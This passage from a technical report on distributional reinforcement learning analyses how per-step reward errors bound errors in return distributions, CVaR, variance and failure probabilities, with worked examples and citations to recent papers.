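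For an episode of H steps, the one-step argument needs a separate return distribution for each step. *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (Wu, Uehara and Sun, 2023) uses an operator that turns the distributions of returns from step h + 1 onwards into those from step h onwards. If dₕ is the maximal distance at step h, then dₕ ≤ ε + γdₕ₊₁, with dH₊₁ = 0 because no reward follows the last step. Applying this inequality backwards from the last step gives d₁ ≤ ε(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), as before, or Hε without discounting. This version covers Markovian policies that change from step to step.

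The fixed-point proof fails if the policy changes along with the return distributions. Suppose each update uses a greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest expected return under the current guess. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always returns 0 and a risky one that returns 1 + δ or −1 + δ with equal probability, for a small δ > 0. Lowering the guess for the risky action by 2δ makes its mean negative, so the greedy policy switches to the safe action. After one update, the distance between the original and lowered guesses has grown from 2δ to 1. *Learning to Control Coupled-Dynamics Environments with Joint Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that repeated updates still converge if there is a unique optimal policy, because the greedy choice eventually stops changing.

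### Matching only the mean reward

Many learned reward functions give a single number for each state and action. If the true reward is random and that number is its mean, the expected return is correct for every fixed policy, but the rest of the return distribution can still be very different from the true one.

Suppose the true reward at each step is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the learned reward is always 1/2. After H steps, the true return is the number of heads in H coin tosses, while the learned return is always H/2. W1 is therefore the average distance between the number of heads and H/2, which is about 0.4√H. When H = 100, W1 is about 4 and the learned return is always 50, but the true return is 40 or less in about 3% of episodes. Someone who needs a return of at least 41 would miss this risk if they looked only at the learned returns.

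The bound is correctly nonzero here, because the two reward laws are 1/2 apart in every Wp. At H = 100 the bound is 50, which is far more than the actual W1 distance but equals the W∞ distance, since a run of 100 tails is possible. An error measured only between mean rewards would be 0, so it couldn't bound the distance between the return distributions. Wu, Zhao and Wu make the same point about learning from demonstrations, where an algorithm that matches only expected returns can't distinguish reward laws with the same mean but different spreads or tails.

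### Matching the laws but not the links

Even if a learned model has the exact distribution of each reward, its distribution of returns can be wrong when a reward is correlated with the next state. For example, in a two-step episode, the first action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. The second reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. The first reward is also 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the true process, the first reward is 1 exactly when the next state is good, but the learned model draws it independently of the next state.

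| Return | True process | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Every reward distribution and transition probability in the learned model is correct, yet W1 is 1/2, because half the probability has to move by 1. The error can also accumulate over an episode. With 50 such pairs, the return differs from 50 by an average of about 5.6 in the true process and 4.0 in the learned model, so W1 is at least 1.6.

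Both proofs rule out this case by assumption. The coupling proof draws each reward from a distribution that doesn't depend on the next state, and Bellemare and colleagues assume that the reward, the transition and the later return are independent. In practice, rewards often do depend on the next state, for instance when an agent gets a reward for reaching a goal. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with High Dimensional Reward* (2024) shows that the reward and the later return are then dependent, but become independent once the next state is known. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) points to cases where the reward becomes part of the next state, or affects the next action through that state. This happens, for example, when an agent's state includes its score.

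If the reward doesn't influence the transitions through the score, the problem can be fixed by comparing the true and learned reward distributions separately for each next state. Let ε be the largest Wp distance between these distributions given the state, the action and the next state. The coupling proof then works as before, since the whole trajectory is known before the rewards are drawn. In the two-step example, given a good next state, the true first reward is always 1, while the learned one is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. The error is 1/2 at the first step and 0 at the second, and their sum equals the actual W1 distance. Gerstenberg and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the process through the joint distribution of the reward and the next state.

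Rewards at different steps can also be correlated. Suppose a designer considers two reward functions equally plausible, one that always gives 1 and one that always gives 0. Only one is right, so the return over 100 steps is either 0 or 100. If a program instead picks one of the two at random at every step, the return is usually close to 50. In both cases each reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the W1 distance between the two return distributions is about 46. Bayesian methods infer a probability distribution over reward functions, and to simulate returns from such a distribution, a program has to draw one function and keep it for the whole episode.

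### The same tools in recent theory

The reward distributions in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* depend on parameters φ, which the algorithm keeps adjusting. Wu, Zhao and Wu assume that, at every state and action, the distributions for any two parameter settings φ₁ and φ₂ are at most L‖φ₁ − φ₂‖ apart in W∞, for some constant L. Summing the discounted gaps along a trajectory shows that no return changes by more than L‖φ₁ − φ₂‖/(1 − γ). The same limit holds for CVaR and for any other risk measure that never changes by more than the largest gap between two returns. With L = 1 and γ = 0.99, a parameter change of 0.001 can shift the risk measure by at most 0.1. The convergence proof needs such a limit because the algorithm's risk estimates have to track a reward that is still changing.

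The assumption excludes some ordinary cases, although Wu, Zhao and Wu call it mild for smooth neural networks. If the reward is 1 with a learned probability and otherwise 0, any change in that probability puts the old and new reward distributions a W∞ distance of 1 apart. Two normal distributions with different standard deviations are infinitely far apart in W∞, because the gap between their quantiles grows without limit in the tails. The algorithm uses a smooth function to squeeze rewards into a bounded range, which solves the problem for normal distributions as long as their standard deviations stay well above zero.

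*Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) studies how accurately one can estimate a return distribution from samples. A simulator supplies n draws of the reward and next state for every state and action, and the algorithm represents each return distribution by m equally likely values. Both the reward distributions and the transition probabilities are unknown, whereas *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follows the common practice of treating the reward distributions as known.

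To separate transition errors from reward errors, Cheng and Zhang introduce a hybrid process with the estimated transition probabilities and the true reward laws. The hybrid differs from the estimated process only in its rewards, so a coupling can give both processes the same next state and later return, and generate both rewards from the same uniform random number. If the estimated cumulative distribution function of a reward differs from the true one by at most Δ, and the true density is at least c everywhere between 0 and 1, the two rewards differ by at most Δ/c.

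For a single reward law, a standard inequality gives Δ ≤ 0.043 with 95% confidence from 1,000 samples. If c = 0.5, the reward error is then at most 0.086 in W∞. If every law were estimated this accurately and γ were 0.9, the reward error could move the return distribution by up to 0.86, where the largest possible return is 10. Guaranteeing this accuracy for all the laws at once takes more samples.

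The hybrid and the true process differ only in their transitions. In general, a small transition error can cause a large W∞ distance, but here the positive reward density leaves no gaps between possible returns, so moving a little probability shifts each quantile only a little. Cheng and Zhang bound the combined error of one update, then use the contraction to bound the W∞ error by that amount divided by 1 − γ. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however large m is.

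This changes if the reward density falls to zero at 0 and 1, because a small error in the cumulative distribution function can then cause a large error in the most extreme quantiles. The 1/√n rate still holds for every m when p is at most 2. For larger p, the bound grows by a factor of m^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 10 when p = 4 and m = 10,000. Cheng and Zhang construct a two-state process in which this growth is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. A learned reward law can therefore be accurate on average long before it is accurate about rare, extreme rewards.

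## Why the bound grows with the length of the episode

A learned reward that is ε too high at every step raises every return by exactly Hε, as in the three-step example. Any bound that covers the worst case must therefore grow at least in proportion to H.

W1 can equal the bound Hε only if, on every path the policy can take, the errors at all steps have size ε and the same sign. The true and learned returns of a single path differ by at most Hε, so W1 reaches Hε only when they differ by that much on every path. The sign may vary between paths. For example, suppose a 200-step episode returns 150 or 50 with equal probability, and the learned reward is 0.0025 too high at each step of the good path and 0.0025 too low at each step of the bad one. The learned returns are then 150.5 and 49.5. The mean is still 100, but W1 is 0.5, the full bound.

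If all episodes have the same length H, a constant reward offset ε doesn't change how policies rank by mean, quantile or CVaR, because it raises each of these by Hε. It can change whether a policy appears to meet a fixed threshold. For example, an offset of 0.0025 over 200 steps makes a true return of 40.7 look like 41.2, so a policy that falls short of a required 41 appears to meet it.

The bound also grows with H partly because the range of possible returns does. Returns lie between 0 and H, so a shift of Hε is a fraction ε of that range, however long the episode. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) fixes the range of the total reward for a similar reason, to separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of adding up more rewards. Dividing by H helps less when rewards are sparse. In a 200-step game that pays 1 for a win and nothing otherwise, the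 true return lies between 0 and 1, so a learned reward that is 0.0025 too high at every step adds 0.5, or half of the true range.

### How accurate each step has to be

The reward error at each step has to be at most w/H to guarantee a W1 distance of at most w over an episode of H steps. For w = 0.5 and H = 200, the limit is 0.0025, a quarter of a percent of the range of a single reward. For H = 2,000, it is 0.00025.

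Rounding errors can easily meet this requirement. Rounding rewards to the nearest multiple of 0.005 gives ε = 0.0025, but an agent that tracks its total reward so far then has about 40,000 possible totals. Doubling the episode length halves the required rounding step and quadruples the number of totals.

If labels are noisy, doubling the episode length quadruples the number needed for each reward. The error in each reward must be halved to keep the same bound, and the error of an average falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of labels. If ratings between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes 14,400 of them to bring the standard error down to 0.0025 for one action in one state. A learned function can share data between states, but its error may not fall any faster as labels are added. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026)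 studies agents that train entirely inside a learned model of the environment and its rewards. In a synthetic control task, the mean squared error of the reward network fell in proportion to N^(−0.96), where N is the number of reward samples, so halving the root-mean-square error took about 4.2 times as much data. This was a favourable case, since the network had the same architecture as the one that generated the true rewards.

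Most errors change the expected return less than the bound allows. Timor and colleagues also tested a bound on the expected discounted return that combines a reward term, ε/(1 − γ), with a term for errors in the dynamics. It held in all 525 test cases and was almost exact in a few. In the median case it was about 29 times too large on one benchmark and 286 times too large on the other. The dynamics term uses worst-case constants, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the excess comes from the reward term.

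### Errors in states the policy rarely visits

Let ε̄ be the average error per step under the policy's occupancy measure. The weighted bound on W1 is then Hε̄, which still grows linearly with H but can be far below Hε.

For example, suppose the reward is wrong by 0.1 in a few unfamiliar states and by 0.0005 everywhere else. With H = 200, the uniform bound is 20, but the weighted bound depends on how much time the policy spends in the unfamiliar states.

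| Share of steps in unfamiliar states | Weighted bound | Uniform bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.09 | 20 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 |

The policy meets the target of 0.5 as long as no more than about 2% of steps have large errors, even though the largest error is 0.1, which is 40 times the limit of 0.0025. But if 1% of steps have errors this large and they all fall in the same 1% of episodes, the returns of those episodes are wrong by 20.

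The weighted bound is also easier to check, because a random sample of the steps a policy takes, with their true rewards, is enough to estimate ε̄. Such a sample can't rule out a larger error elsewhere, so it can't establish the maximum error. Timor and colleagues face this problem in their experiments and use average squared errors on held-out data in place of the maximum errors in their theorem.

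### Errors that repeat and errors that cancel

With ε = 0.01 and H = 400, the worst case is a shift of 4. Suppose instead that a separate coin toss at each step decides whether the error is +0.01 or −0.01. The variances of independent errors add, so the total error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 × √400 = 0.2. This standard deviation grows with the square root of the episode length, and W1 is at most ε√H by the shared-trajectory coupling.

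The actual distance can be far smaller still. If the true return is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 5, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises the standard deviation only to 5.004. The W1 distance is then about 0.003, because the noise is small relative to the existing spread.

Once training ends, a learned reward function's error for a given state and action is fixed, so an agent that returns to the same state and takes the same action collects the same error again. Suppose the error is set by one coin toss for each state-action pair, instead of a new toss at every step, and the agent divides its H = 400 steps equally among k pairs. Each error then counts 400/k times, and the standard deviation of the total is εH/√k.

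| Different state-action pairs in the episode | Visits to each | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 400 | 4 |

For a fixed k, the bound grows linearly with H because a longer episode only repeats the same errors more often. Running more episodes doesn't reduce the error. If the agent follows the same route every time, every episode has the same total error. A neural network may also make similar errors in similar states, so an agent can repeat an error without returning to the same state.

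Errors in the labels can also have a common direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the state of human raters biases their judgments of chatbot answers in a consistent direction for a given class of prompts, and that raters who work under the same conditions can share this bias. Neural networks often tolerate much random label noise, but a reward model is likely to learn a consistent bias as if it were a real preference. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would then reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting the error.

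Timor and colleagues prove a similar contrast for REINFORCE, a basic training method that runs a policy repeatedly and makes actions more likely if high returns follow them. Independent zero-mean noise in the rewards leaves the average update unchanged, and the variance it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/K when the method averages over K episodes. A bias that depends on the state and action generally distorts the average update, and using more episodes does not reduce this distortion. A constant offset is an exception when all episodes have equal length, because it adds the same total to the return under every policy.

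The distinction affects how to spend a labelling budget. In one of their examples, the noise variance is a fixed amount plus a part inversely proportional to the price of a label. According to their bound, it is then better to buy the cheapest labels and run more episodes, but this works only if the errors in cheap labels average to zero.

### Episodes of different lengths

A constant offset is no longer harmless when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts. Suppose a 10-step route has a true return of 1.0 and a 100-step route has a true return of 0.5. If the learned reward is 0.01 too high at every step, the short route appears to return 1.1 and the long one 1.5, so the ranking reverses. Any offset above 0.5/90 (about 0.0056) reverses it. If a policy's episodes have a random length T, the W1 bound is ε times the average of T, so it differs from policy to policy.

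Padding the short route with 90 steps in a final state with zero reward gives both routes the same length. The learned reward is correct in the final state and 0.01 too high everywhere else, so the error is no longer constant. If the learned reward were also 0.01 too high during the padding, the returns would be 2.0 and 1.5, in the right order.

Preference data can leave this offset undetermined. A common model assumes that people prefer whichever of two short segments of behaviour has the higher total reward. If the segments have equal length, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that segments in which the episode ends early help determine the constant. When the researchers removed pairs with such segments from their human data, the policies learned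 using this model became much worse. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) finds the same ambiguity when an algorithm treats another function learned from preferences as a reward. The choice of constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. One remedy is to continue every episode forever in a final state with a reward of 0, which gives the other rewards a fixed reference point.

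The effect is easy to see in adversarial imitation, where the learned reward measures how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's. Depending on the formula, this reward can be positive everywhere, negative everywhere, or able to take either sign. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares all three. With positive rewards, the agent failed in every environment and always used up the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where only completing the task ended the episode. In a task with several ways to end, they produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards that could take either sign.

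A bias of this kind can also make a flawed algorithm perform well in tests. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair of three-state environments that differ only in whether each step's true reward is +1 or −1. An algorithm with a built-in bias toward ending episodes does well on the negative version and badly on the positive one, so testing on only the negative version would hide the flaw.

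Step rewards with a positive average can have the same effect even when they contain no errors. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender system to lead users towards a target item through up to ten intermediate recommendations. Within a few hundred updates, the system produced nearly identical sequences of the maximum length for everyone. Because the average reward per step was positive, adding steps raised the total more easily than finding better items did. Subtracting the average step reward removed the incentive to add steps and improved the final results. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the best sequences may well be long, but training settled on long sequences before it had found good ones.

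Subtracting an average is not always safe. *Stop Summation* (2025) trains language models with a reward for each step of their reasoning. One version subtracted the average step reward of other answers at every step, which penalised answers with more steps even when the total rewards were equal. The model ended up writing a single, extremely long step. When the agent controls the number of steps, shifting every step's reward by a constant changes the objective, so the designer has to choose the level of the reward deliberately.

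### Errors that change where the agent goes

Errors of up to δ in the next-state probabilities can change the expected return by a further ½H(H − 1)δ. Errors in a policy that imitates another can also lower the expected return by an amount on the order of H², because they too change which states come next. Zhu and colleagues prove an identity that shows why the bound grows linearly with H for reward errors and quadratically for transition errors.

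Let Vₕ be the expected reward from step h to the end in the true environment, and V̂ₕ the same quantity in the learned model, both under the same policy. Write P and P̂ for averaging over the next state with the true and the learned probabilities. After averaging over the policy's actions,

Vₕ = rₕ + PVₕ₊₁ and V̂ₕ = r̂ₕ + P̂V̂ₕ₊₁

Subtracting the second equation from the first, and both adding and subtracting PV̂ₕ₊₁, gives

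Vₕ − V̂ₕ = (rₕ − r̂ₕ) + (P − P̂)V̂ₕ₊₁ + P(Vₕ₊₁ − V̂ₕ₊₁)

The last term is the same difference one step later, averaged over the states to which the true environment leads. Substituting the formula into itself until the episode ends gives the difference between the true expected return J and the model's expected return Ĵ:

J − Ĵ = Σₕ E[(rₕ − r̂ₕ) + (P − P̂)V̂ₕ₊₁]

where E averages over the states and actions that the policy reaches at step h in the true environment. The reward part is at most ε at each step, so it adds up to at most Hε. The transition part moves a probability of at most δ between states whose remaining rewards differ by at most H − h. Its total is at most δ times (H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 0, which is ½H(H − 1)δ.

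Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, derive the rate for errors in the policy. They compare two policies in the same environment, including policies that depend on the full history of observations. At each step h, they ask how much the expected return changes if the first policy chooses the current action instead of the second, and the second policy chooses all later actions. The rewards from step h onward total at most H − h + 1. If the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most κ in total variation, the expected return therefore changes by at most (H − h + 1)κ at that step.

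| Error at every step | Largest cost of step h | Largest total | H = 100 | H = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward wrong by ε | ε | Hε | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Next-state probabilities wrong by δ | (H − h)δ | ½H(H − 1)δ | 4.95 | 79.8 |
| Action probabilities wrong by κ | (H − h + 1)κ | ½H(H + 1)κ | 5.05 | 80.2 |

The last two columns assume a per-step error of 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1.

Xie and colleagues study drug schedules for prostate cancer, with a decision every 28 days for about five years, or 65 decisions. They also bound the effect of a change in a patient's parameters that alters both the rewards and the course of the disease. If rewards are again between 0 and 1, and the change moves every reward and every transition probability by up to 0.001, the reward term in the bound is 0.065 and the transition term is 2.08, or 32 times as large.

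The difference in expected returns can grow quadratically with the length of the episode, at least when errors are small. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the true environment pays 1 at every step after the first, while the model has probability δ at each transition of entering a final state that pays nothing. For δ = 0.001, the expected returns differ by 4.79 over 100 steps and by 70.2 over 400, close to the bounds in the table. For δ = 0.01 and H = 400, the actual difference is about 302, but the bound is 798, even though no return can exceed 400. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* explains that the usual proof adds newly misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. Once most of the probability is misplaced, further errors add little to the difference, so it stops growing quadratically.

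*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from these rates that reward error is not severe compared with model error, and leaves it out of a later theorem. The rates support this conclusion only if the two errors are similar in size. Over 100 steps, a reward error of 0.05 can do as much damage as a transition error of 0.001. In the experiment by Timor and colleagues, reward error fell much faster than dynamics error as the amount of data grew, but extra data wouldn't remove a bias that all the labels share.

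The loss from policy errors doesn't always grow as H² either. In behaviour cloning, a program learns to predict the expert's action in each state. If it errs at an average rate e per step in the states the expert visits, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode is at most He. A mistake can lower the return by up to H, so the loss is on the order of H²e. Foster and colleagues cite an older result that this quadratic growth can occur with only three states. They also describe conditions under which the growth is linear. In one case, the agent can ask the expert for advice in the states it reaches itself, and it can recover from mistakes, so that a single wrong action lowers the return by a limited amount however many steps remain.

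Foster and colleagues prove that another condition is sufficient without such advice: the expert never acts at random, and the learner uses one set of parameters for all steps. If training then maximises the probability of the expert's actions, the bound on the chance of a mistake anywhere in the episode doesn't grow with H, and only the return lost through a mistake does. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss as a share of the possible return stayed level or fell slightly as episodes became longer. For experts who do act at random, the number of demonstrations can still have to grow with H².

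With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow much faster than quadratically with H. Two continuous actions are almost never exactly equal, so κ can be 1 even for an excellent imitation, which makes the bound in the table uninformative. The error depends instead on whether the environment damps or amplifies small deviations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in unstable environments the error can grow exponentially with H, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long. A deviation that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, unless something stops it. In the same environment, a reward error of ε per step still changes a fixed policy's return by at most 100ε over those 100 steps.

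## What the bound guarantees for averages, tails and failure probabilities

People usually judge a policy by a few statistics of its return distribution, such as the mean, the average of the worst episodes or the chance of missing a target. How much a reward error can change each statistic depends on which distance between the true and learned return distributions is small. Let X be the true return of a fixed policy and Y its return under the learned reward on the same trajectory. Then |X − Y| ≤ Hε in every episode, which is the W∞ form of the bound. With H = 200 and ε = 0.0025, no return changes by more than 0.5.

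### Means and utilities

The mean return changes by at most W1, because f(x) = x is one of the 1-Lipschitz test functions. Some users don't value every extra point of return equally, and a utility function u describes how much each return is worth to a particular user. If u is L-Lipschitz, then u/L is 1-Lipschitz, so the average utility changes by at most L times W1. For example, someone who needs a return of 41 might subtract three extra points for each point of shortfall. This utility has a slope of 1 above 41 and 4 below it, so L = 4, and if W1 is 0.5, the average utility changes by at most 2.

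*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves the same inequality for distorted means, which average the quantiles of the return with unequal weights. It also notes that the Lipschitz constant L can be very large. For exponential utility, U(X) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], which penalises bad outcomes when λ is negative, L grows exponentially with the range of the returns. With λ = −1 and returns between 0 and 10, L is about 22,000, so the bound is useful only when W1 is tiny.

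The coupling gives a much better bound on the change in exponential utility U, which is at most Hε for any λ. On every trajectory, Y is at most X + Hε. Raising returns never lowers U, and adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to U, so U(Y) ≤ U(X) + Hε. Swapping X and Y gives U(X) ≤ U(Y) + Hε. The argument uses only those two properties of U, so the same bound holds for quantiles, CVaR and the lowest possible return, which also have them.

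### The average of the worst episodes

In terms of the quantile function q, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes is

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(t) dt

If the return is 0 with probability 0.02 and 10 otherwise, the worst 5% of episodes are the 2% of all episodes that return 0 and another 3% that return 10. Their average return is 6, which is the CVaR at α = 0.05. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean over all episodes.

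*A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) defines the level α as the share of outcomes left out of the average, so 0.95 means the worst 5%, and it uses 1/(1 − α) where this report uses 1/α.

Let q̂ be the quantile function of a second return distribution. The two CVaRs differ by at most

(1/α) ∫₀^α |q(t) − q̂(t)| dt ≤ [(1/α) ∫₀^α |q(t) − q̂(t)|ᵖ dt]^(1/p) ≤ Wp/α^(1/p)

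The left-hand side is the average gap between matching quantiles in the worst fraction α. The first step follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average gap never exceeds the p-th root of the average p-th power of the gaps. The second step extends the integral to all quantiles, which cannot decrease it. The extended integral equals Wp to the power p, because matching quantiles is the optimal coupling for every p. The W∞ bound needs no factor depending on α, because no two matching quantiles are further apart than W∞.

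| Distance of at most d | Largest change in CVaR | At α = 0.05 | At α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | d/α | 20d | 100d |
| W2 | d/√α | 4.5d | 10d |
| W4 | d/α^(1/4) | 2.1d | 3.2d |
| W∞ | d | d | d |

Lazzati and Metelli prove the result in the first row. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove the second for an agent's estimates of its costs in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives the general factor.

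If the reward error is at most ε everywhere, the W∞ distance between the return distributions is at most Hε, so CVaR changes by at most Hε at every level α. In the running example this limit is 0.5, even at α = 0.001. A bound of Hε on W1 alone would guarantee only that CVaR changes by at most Hε/α, which at α = 0.05 is 20Hε, or 10 in the example. For random rewards, the CVaR bound again includes the factor 1/α^(1/p) if ε measures the error in the reward distributions in Wp for a finite p.

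One example with H = 1 comes from language-model training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model whose users can choose α at inference. For each prompt, the objective is the CVaR of a reward model's score minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. The two models' probabilities give the penalty exactly, so only the score can be wrong. If every score is within ε of the true reward, the CVaR for each prompt is within ε of its true value at every setting of α, even though each setting gives a different policy. Showing that every score is that accurate is much harder.

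### When the factor 1/α is unavoidable

Suppose a policy's return is 2 in 5% of episodes and 8 in the rest, and the learned reward is too high by 1 at one step that occurs only in the low-return episodes. W1 is 0.05, but CVaR at 0.05 rises from 2 to 3. In general, an error of size 1 only in the worst fraction α of episodes gives W1 = α and changes CVaR at α by 1. It also gives Wp = α^(1/p), so every row of the table holds with equality and the factors can't be made smaller.

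*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses a similar construction in which the probabilities change. A loss that was always 0 now takes a large value b with small probability m. The W1 distance between the two loss distributions is mb, and CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes, rises by mb/α if m is at most α. With m = 0.01, b = 10 and α = 0.05, the W1 distance is 0.1 and CVaR rises by 2.

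The factor matters whenever the guarantee covers only the average error. In the earlier example with errors of 0.1 in a few unfamiliar states, a policy that spent 1% of its steps there had a weighted W1 bound of 0.30. If those steps make up all of the worst 1% of episodes, and the errors all have the same sign, CVaR at 0.01 is wrong by 20, while the mean is wrong by at most 0.30.

It also matters for errors in the transition probabilities, which have a W1 bound but no useful W∞ bound. If every reward is wrong by at most ε and every next-state distribution by at most δ in total variation, CVaR moves by at most

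Hε + H(H − 1)δ/(2α)

For H = 10, ε = δ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the largest possible return is 10, the reward term is 0.1 and the transition term is 9. The reward error therefore has little effect on the tail, but the bound guarantees almost nothing about the tail when the transitions have an error of the same size.

Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *DR2-MPPI*, use the W1 row as a safety margin for robots. Their planner predicts where nearby vehicles will be and computes the CVaR of a loss that grows as the robot approaches them. To allow for wrong predictions, it adds a chosen Wasserstein distance divided by α, which is equivalent to requiring more clearance. At α = 0.05, a distance of 0.094 metres adds 1.88 metres. In a simulated roundabout, the planner collided in 67 of 100 runs without the margin and in none with it. An older CVaR planner with a fixed clearance of 1.88 metres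 also avoided every collision, so the extra clearance can prevent collisions without the rest of the new method. The older planner's average task cost was higher, though (9.95 against 7.29). Beklaryan and colleagues chose 0.094 by trial, so the result doesn't show that the predictions were that accurate. If they had known that every prediction was within 0.094 metres of the truth, a margin of 0.094 metres would have been enough.

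W1 and W∞ differ in how they allow the total error to be distributed. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, look for the worst case of many risk measures within a given Wp distance, for finite p. They describe the difficulty as deciding how to split a single transport budget between the mean, the spread and the shape of the distribution. The worst case for CVaR puts all of the error in the tail. Under a uniform reward error, each episode's return can change by at most Hε, even if other episodes' returns change by less. Every quantile therefore moves by at most Hε, and the gap between two quantiles, such as the interquartile range, changes by at most 2Hε.

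### Standard deviation and variance

For returns between 0 and H, Lazzati and Metelli prove that the variance changes by at most 4H·W1. The variance is the mean of the squared return minus the square of the mean return. The function x² has a slope of at most 2H between 0 and H, so the mean of the squared return changes by at most 2H·W1. The squares of the two means differ by the difference of the means, which is at most W1, times their sum, which is at most 2H, so this term also changes by at most 2H·W1. Since W1 ≤ Hε, the variance changes by at most 4H²ε, which is 400 in the running example.

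The coupling improves this by a factor of four. Standard deviations obey the triangle inequality, so those of X and Y differ by at most the standard deviation of X − Y. Since X − Y lies between −Hε and Hε, that is at most Hε. A quantity between 0 and H has a standard deviation of at most H/2, so

|Var X − Var Y| = |sd X − sd Y| · (sd X + sd Y) ≤ Hε · H = H²ε

In the running example, this is 100. The constant is nearly the best possible. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step in half of all episodes and 0 at every step in the rest, and the learned reward is ε too low in the episodes with reward 1 and ε too high in the others. The variance of the return then falls by H²ε(1 − ε).

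The middle expression is more useful because few return distributions are that spread out. If the learned returns have a standard deviation of 5, the true standard deviation is at most 5.5, and the learned variance is off by at most 0.5 × 10.5 = 5.25.

### The chance of missing a target

The probability of a return of t or less is the average of a function that is 1 up to t and 0 above it. This function jumps at t, so it isn't Lipschitz for any L, and a small change in the returns can change the probability a lot. In the first section's example, the return is always 5 under the true reward and always 5.01 under the learned one, so the probability of a return of 5.005 or less drops from 1 under the true reward to 0 under the learned one.

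The coupling does limit how far the threshold has to move. Let F₁(t) be the probability that the true return is at most t, and F₂(t) the same under the learned reward. If Y ≤ t in some episode, then X ≤ t + Hε in that episode, and if X ≤ t − Hε, then Y ≤ t. Therefore

F₁(t − Hε) ≤ F₂(t) ≤ F₁(t + Hε)

The bound also holds with the two rewards swapped, which is useful when only the learned returns are available. If the learned return falls below 41.5 in at most 5% of episodes, then the true return falls below 41 in at most 5%. The policy in the earlier example that appeared to reach 41 but didn't would fail this stricter test.

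The failure probability itself changes by at most the probability that the true return lies within Hε of the threshold, on one side or the other. If the true return has a density of at most M in that range, then

|F₂(t) − F₁(t)| ≤ M · Hε

A process with finitely many trajectories has no density, but a smooth curve can approximate its return distribution well when there are many closely spaced returns. Suppose the true return is roughly normal with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 5. The density is at most 0.08, so no failure probability is wrong by more than 4 percentage points. At a threshold of 41, the true failure probability is 2.3%, and the band allows learned values from 1.8% to 2.9%. This range is narrow in absolute terms, but someone who expects ten failures could be off by two or three.

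A bound on W1 alone gives a much weaker guarantee for the failure probability. For any distance c > 0, the optimal coupling moves at most W1/c of the probability mass farther than c, so the failure probability changes by at most Mc + W1/c. Choosing c to minimize this bound gives 2√(M·W1). With M = 0.08 and W1 = 0.5, the bound is 40 percentage points instead of 4.

### Errors in the agent's own estimate

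All these guarantees compare two exact distributions, the policy's returns under the true reward and under the learned one. Many agents also estimate their return distribution, usually with a neural network, and this estimate can be wrong even if the learned reward is perfect. If the estimate is within W1 distance d of the exact distribution under the learned reward, a CVaR computed from it can be wrong by up to Hε + d/α. The d/α term can be large even when Hε is small.

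Some of this error comes from how the agent stores return distributions. Marthe and colleagues study an agent that knows the environment exactly but stores each distribution as N equally likely values. For rewards between 0 and 1, the rounding errors over H steps add up to a W1 error of at most H²/(2N). With 70 steps and N = 1,000, this bound is 2.45, and the corresponding bound on the error in the CVaR of the worst 10% is 24.5. In a 70-step test with coin-toss rewards, the actual W1 error was about half its bound, and the CVaR error grew with the square of the horizon, as predicted.

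Keswani and colleagues study agents that have to keep their costs below a limit β. Here δ is the root-mean-square error of the estimated cost quantiles. If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR is at most β + δ/√α, which is 29.5 for β = 25, δ = 1 and α = 0.05. If only the estimated mean is within the limit, the true CVaR could be as high as (β + δ)/α, which is 520 for the same values. However, finding δ for a trained network requires comparing its estimates with real outcomes.

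### An audit of learned return distributions

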